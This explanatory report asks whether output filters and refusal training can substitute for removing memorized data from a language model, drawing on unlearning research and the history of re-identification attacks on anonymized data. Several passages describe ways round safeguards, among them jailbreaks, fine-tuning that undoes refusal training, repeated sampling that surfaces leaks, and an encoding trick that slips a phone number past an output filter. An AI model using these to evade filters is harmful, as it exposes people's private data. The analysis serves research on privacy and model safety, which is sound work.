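# Whether filtering a model's outputs can substitute for removing what it knows

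## What masking and removal are, and how to tell whether either protects

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Current systems have billions of them. The training texts contain a lot of material that someone may later want to keep from users, such as private addresses, copyrighted books or instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Developers can mask this material or remove it. Masking stops the material from appearing in the model's outputs but leaves it in the weights. Removal makes the model resemble one that never learned the material. Masking is far easier, and a developer can add it to a finished model in an afternoon, so it matters a great deal whether masking can substitute for removal.

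### How a model stores a phone number

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the harmless example of training data that contains the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". The training program has the model predict each next piece of the sentence, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct digits more likely. It does the same with every other text, adjusting the same weights each time. If the sentence occurs often enough, the finished model will complete "Susan's phone number is" with the right digits. Researchers call it memorization when the weights store training text that the model can reproduce exactly or almost exactly, and they call getting that text back out extraction.

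*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate that models can hold roughly two bits of knowledge per weight. Susan's ten-digit number amounts to about 33 bits, so it needs the capacity of about seventeen weights. But there is no separate set of seventeen weights to erase, because a single weight helps store many facts. Models represent more things than they have separate places for by letting the representations overlap, which is called superposition.

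Experiments on simple facts show how this makes deletion difficult. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how two models of eight billion weights each complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". These models compute in layers, each passing its result to the next. They replaced the values at chosen layers with values from a sentence about someone else, such as Bill Gates, and checked whether the answer was still "German". If it was, the model did not need those layers. Recalling most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one spare route, a different set of layers that could produce the same answer but that the model does not normally use, so disabling the usual route may leave the spare one working.

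Removal can also fail when the question format changes. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched four models for the components that one fact depends on in one question format. In a test on the official languages of countries, switching off those components cut accuracy in the targeted format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. An engineer might therefore stop a model from answering "What is Susan's phone number?" but leave it able to pick her number from a list of four.

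Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* that suppressing certain single neurons in the model Qwen2.5-7B erased its recall about one person or thing and left the rest intact. But the effect varied between model families, and suppressing such a neuron would block recall of everything about Susan, not just her phone number. The neuron may also only control access to facts stored elsewhere. A fairly clean cut seems possible for some entities in some models, but a developer who receives a deletion request cannot count on it.

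### Five measures on one scale

The available measures run from those that leave the weights alone to those that keep the material out of them altogether.

| Measure | Do the weights change? | What they still hold of Susan's number |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | No | All of it |
| Output filter | No | All of it |
| Refusal training | Yes | Usually all of it, with a tendency to decline on top |
| Unlearning | Yes | Anything from all of it to faint traces, depending on the method |
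| Exclusion from the training data | The model trains without the number | Nothing from the excluded texts, though copies may survive in others |

An input filter checks the request before it reaches the model. Someone who asks for Susan's number gets a stock reply, and the model never runs. An output filter lets the model write its answer, then blocks or alters the text before the user sees it. Either filter may be a list of forbidden strings or a safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful. Filters make two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. A list containing 555-123-4567 misses the same number spelled out in words. A filter that blocks all phone numbers catches the spelled-out version but also raises a false alarm when the answer contains the nearest pharmacy's number.

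Bogen and colleagues also point out that an operator who wants a filter to block a particular item has to keep enough information to recognize it. Facebook, for example, once asked people to upload the intimate pictures of themselves that they wanted kept off its platform. Similarly, if a filter blocked Susan's number, the number would be in the model's weights and, in some form, in the filter as well.

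In refusal training, the developer gives the model examples of requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until declining becomes the likely response. This can leave the link between Susan and her digits almost intact, so the digits may still be exposed by a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. In unlearning, the developer tries to remove the link itself, changing the trained model so that it behaves as if Susan's sentence had never been in the data. One way is to run the training step in reverse to make the digits less likely. Much unlearning only hides what it targets. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) found no method in their survey that matches a model trained without the material.

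Exclusion means deleting the sentence before training begins. For an existing model, this requires training a new one from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive. Exclusion can also be incomplete. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs from Disney World. Removing one person's data can even expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text containing e-mail addresses. They collected the addresses it produced in response to 25,000 prompts, deleted those from the data and trained again. The deleted addresses stopped appearing, but others appeared for the first time. The same prompts stopped producing new addresses only after four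 rounds.

Bogen and colleagues sort all such measures by their goal. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on the weights, while suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in outputs. Refusal training and most unlearning methods for language models change the weights but still count as suppression, because they offer no guarantee about what remains in the weights. Achieving one goal doesn't ensure the other. A suppressed phone number may still be in the weights, and a model that never trained on the number may still produce it, from a copy or by generalizing from what it has learned about phone numbers.

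### Comparing a model with one that never saw the data

Whether removal has happened is a question with a definite reference point, the retrained reference model: a model trained from scratch without the chosen material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that come close to it. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget, here every text that contains Susan's number. Let Θ′ be the model after treatment and Θ_R the model that training produces from D without F. Removal has succeeded if

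**Dist( L(Θ′), L(Θ_R) ) ≤ τ, where Θ_R ~ Train(D ∖ F)**

Training involves chance, so the same data can yield somewhat different models, and L stands for the resulting spread of possibilities. Dist is a measure of the distance between two such spreads, and τ is the largest distance the tester will accept. The tester may compare the weights themselves or the answers the models give to a set of prompts. A common version of the test demands that, for every set S of possible results,

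**Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ**

and that the same hold with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. When ε and δ are close to zero, no result is much likelier from one model than from the other.

A model retrained without Susan's phone number, when given the prompt "Susan's phone number is 555-123-", will probably invent four digits, and it will guess the right ones about once in ten thousand attempts. A treated model that gives the right digits half the time fails the test. So does a model that refuses every time, because the retrained model would have invented a number. Yoon and colleagues criticize many published evaluations for counting any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting, which rewards blanket refusal. An output filter fails for a simpler reason, which is that it doesn't change the weights produced by training on Susan's number.

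Critics object that nobody can retrain a frontier model to check a single deletion. Yoon and colleagues accept this and ask for the best available substitute, such as a smaller retraining study, or else a more modest name for what the method does. A harder objection is that the retrained model may be the wrong model to imitate. If a friend's web page also lists Susan's number and the tester left that page out of F, the retrained model may recite the number, and a treated model that also recites it passes. Yoon and colleagues consider that correct because the test concerns only the influence of F, but Susan's number is still exposed. Bogen and colleagues stress that the choice of F is also partly arbitrary, because no rule settles how many related texts belong in it. Yoon and colleagues grant that reliable non-disclosure is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs. The test can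 establish removal, but judging whether a stranger who knows Susan's name could get her number from the model requires a separate standard.

### Protection depends on access and cost

European privacy regulators have a draft of such a standard. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the EDPB, the board that brings the EU's data protection authorities together, bases its test on how likely it is that a particular party could identify a person using the means that party is reasonably likely to use. The same data can be anonymous for one party and personal for another. Applied to Susan's number, this means a measure protects it against an attacker with a given kind of access and a given budget if the attacker's best chance of learning it is hardly better than if the number had never been in the training data. The budget covers money, time, skill and the risk of losing an account.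 The attacker may also have auxiliary information, meaning facts they already know, such as Susan's area code, that reduce what they need to get from the model.

For language models, three levels of access make most of the difference.

**Asking questions** means the attacker types prompts and reads answers. All five measures are in force, and the provider can log requests, limit them, close accounts and repair a filter overnight. Shankar and colleagues judge suppression sufficient against casual questioning, but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works.

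**Fine-tuning through a provider's service.** Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Some providers train a private copy of a model on examples a customer uploads, then give the customer access to it. The provider keeps the weights and can keep filters around the new copy. Refusal training and unlearning are more exposed because they exist only in the weights, which fine-tuning changes. The customer need not intend any harm. Borkar and colleagues found that e-mail addresses that no prompt had extracted at one stage of training became extractable after further training on ordinary text. These addresses accounted for up to a third of the memorization they observed. The main cause was overlap between names in the new text and the old addresses. When they removed the overlapping text, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped appearing. They ran their own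 models and did not test a commercial service, but a company that fine-tunes on a customer directory containing many of the same names does much the same thing.

**Holding the weights.** Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) notes that recipients can copy and examine released weights without limit, and that a provider can withdraw a service that only answers queries but cannot take back the weights. Input and output filters are separate programs, so an attacker can leave them out. He can also read the probability the model assigns to each possible next digit, and fine-tune the model as often as he likes without anyone noticing. At this level of access, Susan's number is protected only by the effects of training or later changes to the weights.

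### Average error and worst-case error

A filter that stops 99 of 100 test requests for Susan's number has an average miss rate of one percent. That average doesn't measure how well the filter protects against an attacker, because he will look for the one wording that gets through and then use it. The average is the right measure for false alarms, which affect ordinary users asking ordinary questions.

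Repeating a prompt can make a rare leak almost certain to appear. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can give different answers. If one answer in a hundred contains the number, a person who asks a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of seeing it, and one who asks five hundred times has a chance above 99 percent. (Auxiliary information helps the person recognize it among the wrong ones.) *Leak@k* (2025) therefore scores unlearning by the most revealing of k sampled answers instead of a typical one.

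Averages over people mislead in a similar way. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared attacks tuned to individual records with attacks tuned to the average record, on image classifiers that had supposedly unlearned some of their training pictures. At a one percent false-alarm rate, the individually tuned attack's detection rate was about twelve times as high on one standard image collection and about nine times as high on another. Image classifiers are much simpler than language models, so these ratios may not carry over. But unusual records probably leave stronger traces than typical ones in language models too, and a test that averages over everyone dilutes those traces.

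A failed attack is weak evidence for the same reason. It shows only that one method found nothing, perhaps because the method was poor. Brännvall and colleagues contrast it with formal evidence such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change what a system reveals to any attacker. They give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Run on a thousand training records, it will raise about one flag by chance even if nothing leaks, so a few more flags from real leaks would not stand out. Susan's number could be among those leaks, and the developer would still report that the model had passed.

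## The record of anonymized data: names removed, answers blurred, people still found

Long before language models had output filters, hospitals, statistical offices and companies were hiding facts in data they wanted to keep using. Some deleted the names from their records and published the rest. Others kept the records on their own computers and gave outsiders only totals, often slightly blurred. Both practices are masking, because they hide only the name or the exact value. Researchers have been attacking such data for about thirty years. Their results are relevant to language models because a published dataset is much like an open-weight model, and a system that answers questions about hidden records is more like a model behind an output filter.

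### Published records with the names removed

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, a Massachusetts agency that buys health insurance for state employees, gave researchers records of every employee's hospital visits. It removed names, addresses and social security numbers but left nearly a hundred other details, including ZIP code, birth date and sex. William Weld, the governor, assured the public that this protected patients' privacy. *Broken Promises of Privacy* (Ohm, 2010) recounts how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, went looking for Weld's records. She paid twenty dollars for the voter roll of Cambridge, where he lived, which listed the same three details next to each voter's name. Six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date. Three were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his hospital records, and she sent them to his office with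 his diagnoses and prescriptions included.

Latanya Sweeney calculated from census data that ZIP code, birth date and sex together uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans. Philippe Golle could not reproduce that figure and instead found 61 to 63 percent.

AOL made a similar mistake in August 2006, when it published 20 million searches by 650,000 users. It had replaced each username with a number so that researchers could see which searches came from the same person. Two New York Times reporters examined the searches by user 4417749, which included landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people called Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision. The reporters soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL fired the researcher who had released the data, along with his supervisor, and its chief technology officer resigned.

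Two months after AOL's release, Netflix published about 100 million movie ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, and offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend movies. Each record contained a subscriber number and a list of movies with ratings and dates. Netflix told contestants that customers probably couldn't reliably identify even their own ratings, because the data covered only a sample and the company had altered some of it. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested the claim about alterations by locating two acquaintances in the data. At most 1 of the first person's 306 ratings had been altered, and at most 5 of the second person's 229.

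### How a few movies identify a subscriber

Narayanan and Shmatikov then asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find her record. Suppose a colleague mentions a few movies over lunch and says roughly what she thought of them and when she saw them. Their algorithm looks for her record as follows.

1. It compares the attacker's list with each of the 480,189 records, movie by movie. A movie earns a record more points the closer the rating and date are to what the attacker knows. The points fall off gradually, on a scale of 1.5 stars for ratings and 30 days for dates.
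2. It multiplies the points for each movie by the weight 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated that movie. A film that 100 people rated therefore counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 people rated.
3. It adds up the weighted points to give each record a score.
4. It subtracts the second-highest score from the highest and divides the gap by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is below 1.5, the algorithm reports no match. Otherwise it returns the record with the highest score.

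Because the scores are sums, one wrong detail lowers the true record's score by a few points without ruling it out. The last step guards against false matches, which matter because seven out of eight customers were not in the data. To test this step, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the algorithm again. With high probability, it correctly reported that the person was not in the data.

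The algorithm could uniquely identify 99 percent of records from eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough to identify 68 percent. For most of the remaining subscribers, the attacker lacked only about 3 of the roughly 19 bits of information needed to find one person among 480,189, which is equivalent to choosing among eight records. Without any dates, an attacker who knew six out of eight movies outside the 500 most popular could single out 84 percent of records.

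A short calculation explains why the numbers are so small. Suppose that every wrong record disagrees with the target on at least a share δ of the target's movies. If the attacker knows m of those movies, chosen at random, a given wrong record agrees on all of them with probability at most (1 − δ)^m. Among N records, the expected number of complete false matches is therefore at most

**N · (1 − δ)^m**

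With N = 480,189 and δ = ½, twenty-six movies bring this below 0.01. If Netflix had published twice as many records, the attacker would have needed only one more movie. In practice, people's tastes overlap much less than this example assumes. Most subscribers had no near neighbor in the data, even when Narayanan and Shmatikov compared only which movies people had rated, without the ratings or dates.

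They also tested the method with real outside information, using public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they collected ratings from only a few dozen users. For two of these users, the best-matching Netflix records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best match. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2. One of the two had private Netflix ratings that suggested his politics, his religious views and his attitude to gay people, none of which his public ratings revealed.

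Ohm drew a general conclusion from these cases: "Data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both." Privacy laws had long listed identifying fields, such as names and social security numbers, and exempted data once the custodian had removed them. But nobody had thought of movie ratings as identifying, and which details identify a person depends on what the attacker knows. Ohm also argued that the harm accumulates, since every successful match gives the attacker more outside information for the next one.

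### The dispute over how many people are at risk

The famous cases identified very few people by name. In 2014 Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro published a defense of de-identification, which means deleting or coarsening identifying details. They pointed out that the Netflix study had confidently identified only two of 480,189 subscribers, or 0.0004 percent. Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, replied that this number reflects how many people the researchers tried to find. If someone made a video showing how to defeat one car's security system, they wrote, nobody would conclude that the other 999,999 cars of that model were safe. The relevant result was that an attacker who knew a little about a subscriber had a more than 80 percent chance of finding them.

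Cavoukian and Castro made a better argument for coarsening, which means making details less precise. By their figures, replacing the full birth date with month and year cuts the share of people whom the three details single out from 63 percent to 4.2 percent. They conceded, though, that records with a great many details per person may need other protection, such as legal agreements with the researchers who receive them. Narayanan and Felten thought this concession defeated the argument, because most interesting datasets now contain that many details per person. The average Netflix record contained 213 ratings, each with a date, and coarsening them enough to make people's records alike would leave little for a recommendation algorithm to learn from.

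The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone can quantify the risk. The organizers of the Heritage Health Prize, a contest to predict patients' future health, released insurance claims that a team under Khaled El Emam had de-identified. The team estimated the probability of re-identifying an individual at 0.0084. It assumed, among other things, that an attacker wouldn't know the order of a patient's medical events, such as whether the heart attack came before the broken arm. The organizers asked Narayanan to attack the data. When he assumed instead that the attacker knew the year of each visit, up to 12.5 percent of patients were identifiable. He still thought El Emam's team had de-identified the data as well as anyone could, and he knew of no large public database of medical visits that an attacker could have used.

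Both estimates may be correct for the attackers they describe. A custodian who publishes data has to choose one in advance, without knowing what a patient's neighbor remembers or what data brokers will sell in ten years. Coarsening the data reduces the danger from strangers who search in bulk much more than the danger from a former spouse looking for one person.

### Two totals that reveal one salary

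One response to these failures was to stop publishing records and answer questions about them instead. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes these query-based systems, in which the custodian keeps the data and analysts send in questions and receive totals or averages over many people. As with a filtered language model, the only protection is control over the answers.

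A company with five employees might have a payroll system that never discloses an individual salary and refuses any question about fewer than four people. An outsider could still work out what one employee, Emma, earns by asking for two totals. If the total pay is $310,000 for all five employees and $248,000 for those hired before 2020, which happens to be everyone except Emma, then her salary is the difference, $62,000.

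Neither total reveals anyone's pay on its own, so a filter that checks each answer separately will pass both. The company could have the system refuse the second question once it has answered the first. But the system would then have to track every question each analyst has asked, and two analysts could still ask one question each and combine the answers.

Blurring the answers helps for a while. If the system adds a random error of about $5,000 to each total, the difference between two totals gives Emma's salary only to within about $7,000. But if it draws a new error every time, the outsider can ask each question a hundred times and average the answers, which reduces his uncertainty to about $700.

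### How much noise prevents reconstruction

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out in 2003 how much such a system needs to blur its answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) presents the result in a simple setting. A database holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of n people, for example whether they have a certain disease. The attacker can't ask about anyone by name, but he knows the other facts about them and uses those to pick out groups. He asks how many people in a group have the disease, and every answer may be wrong by up to αn.

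An attacker who asks about every possible group can recover the secrets of all but 4αn people, where n is the number of people in the database and α is the largest error allowed in an answer, as a fraction of n. He writes down any list of yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within that error. If answers are off by up to 5 percent of the database (α = 0.05), he gets at least 80 percent of the secrets right.

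Such a list can be wrong about at most 4αn people. Suppose it were wrong about more. Then it would have either more than 2αn false noes or more than 2αn false yeses. Say it is the false noes. The attacker has asked about every group, including the one made up of exactly those people. The true count for that group is more than 2αn, while the count from his list is zero. But the answer he received was within αn of the truth, and his list had to be within αn of the answer, so the two counts can differ by at most 2αn. A list with that many mistakes therefore could not have fitted the answers.

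Asking about every group takes 2^n questions, which is hopeless even for a hundred people. Dinur and Nissim therefore proved a more practical version:

**With a number of random questions proportional to n, and errors of at most E, an attacker can recover all but about E² of the n secrets.**

"About" here means up to a constant factor. The attack succeeds when E² is much smaller than n, which means the errors are well below √n. For a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100, so a system that answers many questions with errors of only a few people reveals nearly everyone's secret. The attacker can compute the secrets quickly with linear programming, a standard method for finding the numbers that best satisfy a large set of linear conditions. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues quote a textbook's summary of this line of work: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy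 privacy."

Errors above √n do not guarantee privacy, however. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues give the example of a system that throws away a random half of its records and answers from the rest. No attacker could reconstruct three quarters of the secrets, because half of them are gone, but the system may still reveal everything about the people whose records it kept.

### The attacks on Diffix

Aircloak sold a product called Diffix that it said would avoid this trade-off. Diffix sat between analysts and a database and answered unlimited questions, adding only a little noise. Aircloak reported that the French data protection authority had judged Diffix's output anonymous under European law.

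Diffix's main idea was sticky noise. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), the designers' description of one version, explains that the system computes its random errors from the question and the data. One part of the error depends only on each condition in the question, such as "age = 37", so the same condition always produces the same error and averaging repeated answers does not remove it. The designers added another part, which also depends on which people the answer covers, to block subtractions like the one that exposed Emma's pay. Diffix also suppressed very small counts and banned many operations that analysts might use to rephrase a question.

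From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could defeat its system. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) describe doing so with a version of the 2003 attack. They knew the client numbers in a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank and wanted to find out which loans had the status "C".

The attack calls for random groups of clients, which were hard to select because a random group normally takes many conditions to describe, and Diffix added more noise for each condition in a question. Cohen and Nissim kept the description short by having the system multiply each client number by a prime, raise the result to a power such as 0.7, and select the client according to one digit of the answer. That digit has nothing to do with loans, so the selection is as good as random. They asked 3,500 such questions about a range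 containing 73 clients, and Diffix's errors had a standard deviation of 4. Linear programming then correctly recovered the status of all 73 loans, and did the same for three other ranges, with 110, 130 and 142 clients.

The attack had required knowing the client numbers in advance, but the researchers showed in a simulation of Diffix that an attacker could find most of these too. Given 100 possible numbers, the method identified 11 of the 12 in use, with no false positives. Each computation took less than four seconds on a laptop.

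Gadotti and colleagues attacked the noise itself. Suppose an attacker knows five details about Bob that together fit nobody else in the database, and wants to know whether Bob has HIV. He asks how many people without HIV match four of the details. He then asks how many of those people don't match the fifth, which excludes Bob.

If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group. The groups are then identical, so nearly all the sticky noise is identical too and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If Bob doesn't have HIV, the first group contains him and the second doesn't. Diffix computes part of its noise from who is in the group, so that part differs between the two answers. Under the noise formula, the variance of the difference is 2 in the first case and 12 in the second. By varying which detail he leaves out, the attacker can collect several such differences and infer Bob's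 status from the noise that was supposed to hide it.

On four real datasets, a refined version of the attack inferred a private fact about at least 93 percent of the people, with 93.3 to 97.1 percent accuracy and a median of 304 questions per person. When Gadotti and colleagues used at most 32 questions per person, they could still target 55.4 percent of people and were right 91.7 percent of the time, so a limit on questions would have had to be very strict to stop them.

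Aircloak reported fixing the weaknesses that both successful teams in its contest had found. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version, explains that analysts can no longer specify which people an answer may include. It also describes a variant of the reconstruction attack for tables with long random identifiers that the attacker already knows, so the designers evidently did not consider the problem fully solved.

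### The 2010 census

In the largest demonstration, the US Census Bureau attacked its own published data. It had released a huge number of tables from its 2010 census, each giving counts for small areas, which in effect answered many overlapping questions. Bureau researchers computed individual records that would produce those tables, then linked the records to outside files containing names. They estimated that this could re-identify 179 million people, about 58 percent of the population.

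Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables. The Bureau had picked one of them, and another would attach different names to the records. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper also objected that the Bureau had not compared its matches with what chance would give. Anyone who guesses that a city block contains a 35-year-old woman will often be right without looking at the tables.

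The objections are good, because the tables are dangerous only to the extent that they improve on guesses an attacker could make without them. They considerably weaken the figure of 179 million, but they have less force against the later and more detailed *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), which reports that an attacker could infer some people's race and ethnicity with high precision. Its researchers also applied the Bureau's new protection system, built for the 2020 census, to the 2010 data. The apparent re-identification rate and the precision for the most vulnerable groups both fell sharply, which would be hard to explain if all the matches had been luck.

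### Differential privacy as a limit on the total

The Bureau's new system uses differential privacy. Its limit on one person's influence holds whatever the attack, whereas Diffix tried to block known attacks. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]**

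The formula resembles the test for removal, but it compares data with and without one person's record. With ε = 0.1, including Emma in the payroll data makes no output more than about 11 percent more likely. This limit does not depend on what the attacker already knows, so it holds whether the attacker is a stranger or her closest colleague.

It also applies to many answers together. If a system gives two answers with independent noise, the probability of seeing that pair is the product of the two separate probabilities. Each can change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the product can change by at most e^(2ε), and for k answers by at most e^(kε). This bound accounts for combining answers that look harmless separately, as the attacks on Emma's salary and on Diffix did. For a hundred answers at ε = 0.1, the bound is e^10, or about 22,000, which is too loose to give meaningful protection.

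An operator therefore fixes a total for ε, usually called the privacy budget, and divides it among the questions. Each count needs random noise of typical size 1/ε. If the total is 1 and the operator expects a hundred questions, each question gets 0.01 and each count will be off by about 100. Repeating a question uses up as much of the budget as asking a new one, so averaging the repeated answers brings no advantage. Once the budget runs out, the system must stop answering.

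Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, explains that differential privacy grew out of a problem that remains even when a custodian fully controls who can use the data and for what purpose, because the statistics are meant to be released. The method makes answers less accurate and limits use of the data. Gadotti and colleagues noted in 2018 that no practical version for general-purpose data analysis was in wide use, and that software faults can undo the mathematical guarantee. They thought that systems without such a guarantee could still be useful if operators added several layers of defense and kept records of who had asked what.

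### Language models as re-identification tools

Differential privacy can protect figures that a custodian computes from a table, but not people who have already published thousands of words under a pseudonym. For a long time these people were fairly safe in practice, because the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on Netflix's data needs columns of movies and dates, and human investigators, who can work from ordinary prose, are slow and expensive.

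Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify people from anonymized data. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They used a language model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person for 25 and declined to guess for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

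For larger tests they built a pipeline that follows the same plan as the Netflix algorithm. A language model lists the identifying details in a person's posts, such as employer, city and hobbies. The system converts each list into numbers that represent its meaning and finds the candidates whose numbers are closest. A language model then reads the best hundred or so, picks the most likely match, and rates its confidence. If the confidence is too low, the system makes no guess.

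Lermen and colleagues gave this pipeline 987 LinkedIn profiles and had it search for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At a confidence threshold where 99 percent of its guesses were right, it found 45.1 percent of the people. A version of the Netflix method, adapted to details such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1 percent. Most of the gain came from having a model read and compare the candidates, since searching by similarity alone found only 4.4 percent.

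People who wrote more were easier to find. In a test with Reddit users who discussed films in different forums, with the threshold at 90 percent, the system linked 3.1 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each user's comment history into two parts a year apart, and the system reconnected a third of the histories at 99 percent precision.

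Nearly all these people were easier targets than someone who is trying to hide. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, and people who do that are probably less careful about what else they write. The models may also have memorized some of the posts during training. A smaller test avoided the first problem by using interviews Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with identifying details partly redacted. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists who had talked about their past research. Lermen and colleagues judged that it got nine right and two wrong, but they had no list of the real names to check against, so even the nine are uncertain.

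The results are still bad news for anyone who published masked text assuming that unmasking it was too much trouble. The models in these tests are now about a year old, and the interviews and forum posts are still available to newer ones. Lermen and colleagues were pessimistic about AI companies blocking this use of their models, because the attack consists of summarizing, searching and ranking, which look like ordinary tasks.

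### Databases and filtered language models compared

Checking one answer at a time has the same weakness in a language model as in a database, because a user may be able to piece together forbidden information from individually harmless answers. The filter may also leak information, as Diffix's noise did, because what it blocks depends on the secret. Suppose a provider blocks the phone number 555-123-4567 to protect Susan and lets other numbers through. Someone who knows the first six digits could ask the model to repeat each of the ten thousand possible numbers and see which one the filter blocks. Blocking every phone number would prevent this but cause more false alarms.

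Dinur and Nissim's theorem is harder to apply to language models. It assumes that every answer is a count with a known maximum error, and that the attacker knows exactly whom each count covers. A language model's answers are not sums over its training data. The model may never have stored the fact an attacker wants, and it may generate a false one. So no amount of questioning is guaranteed to reveal a particular phone number, and an attacker who gets one still has to find out whether it is real.

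A census is useful only if it releases information about the people in it, which is why Ohm found that usefulness and anonymity conflict. By contrast, a chatbot can refuse every request for a private phone number and still write software just as well. The conflict returns when dangerous knowledge is close to useful knowledge. In chemistry, for example, a filter that blocks everything related to poisons will also block questions a pharmacist needs answered.

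Differential privacy can protect only some kinds of secret in a trained model. It limits how much any one person's data can influence the model, so a developer can use it to protect a number that appears only in that person's data. But instructions for making a nerve agent may appear in hundreds of documents by different writers, and limiting the influence of each document does little to stop a model from learning what they have in common.

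A published dataset differs most clearly from a served model in what can be done after someone finds a weakness. Narayanan and Felten describe New York City's release of records of about 173 million taxi trips, which disguised driver and cab identifiers with a simple mathematical scrambling that outsiders could reverse. Once they had reversed it, the city could not withdraw the copies or make anyone exchange them for a safer version. The developer of an open-weight model likewise cannot withdraw or replace the copies people have downloaded.

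The provider of a served model can still repair its filter, as Aircloak repaired Diffix, and watch for suspicious use. Monitoring should catch someone who asks 3,500 questions about the seventh decimal of a client number raised to the power 0.7, but it might miss 32 ordinary-looking questions spread over several accounts. Narayanan and Felten consider repair after each attack a poor way to secure even software, because attackers keep finding new tricks and the underlying design stays weak. The provider also has to learn of an attack before it can repair the filter. Cohen and Nissim were taking part in a contest and told Aircloak what they had done. A thief using the same method would have kept quiet, and would still have had the loan records after a later repair.

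## What has been proved about the limits of filters

Several groups of researchers have tried to prove that repairing a filter after each attack can never remove all its weaknesses. Their proofs make different assumptions about the model, the attacker and the filter, and those assumptions determine how far each proof applies to a real chatbot.

### A phone number in a sentence about birds

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes little more than that the model follows instructions. A user can ask such a model to disguise its answer, for example by giving Susan's phone number, 555-123-4567, as a sentence in which the number of letters in each word is the next digit. The model could reply, "Today three birds, I am not sure which, landed outside." An output filter that looks for phone numbers lets this sentence through, and the user recovers the number by counting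 letters.

In the formal version, outputs have a maximum length, and the provider sorts all possible outputs into permitted and forbidden ones. The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes. A disguised answer counts as forbidden if the user can decode it, because he learns the same thing from it. The filter checks the output without knowing the code. Under these assumptions:

**The filter must either permit every output or forbid every output.**

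To see why, suppose the filter permits some output z and forbids some output y. Some reversible code turns y into z, such as the one that swaps them and leaves every other output unchanged. The user may have asked for that code, in which case z is y encoded and the filter should forbid it. So the filter cannot permit z after all.

Nobody could request that particular code without already knowing the forbidden answer. A real attacker needs a code, such as letter counts, that works on an answer he hasn't seen, and a model that applies it without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues noted that the models of 2023 often got arithmetic wrong, but that a model with a code interpreter can use a program to do the encoding.

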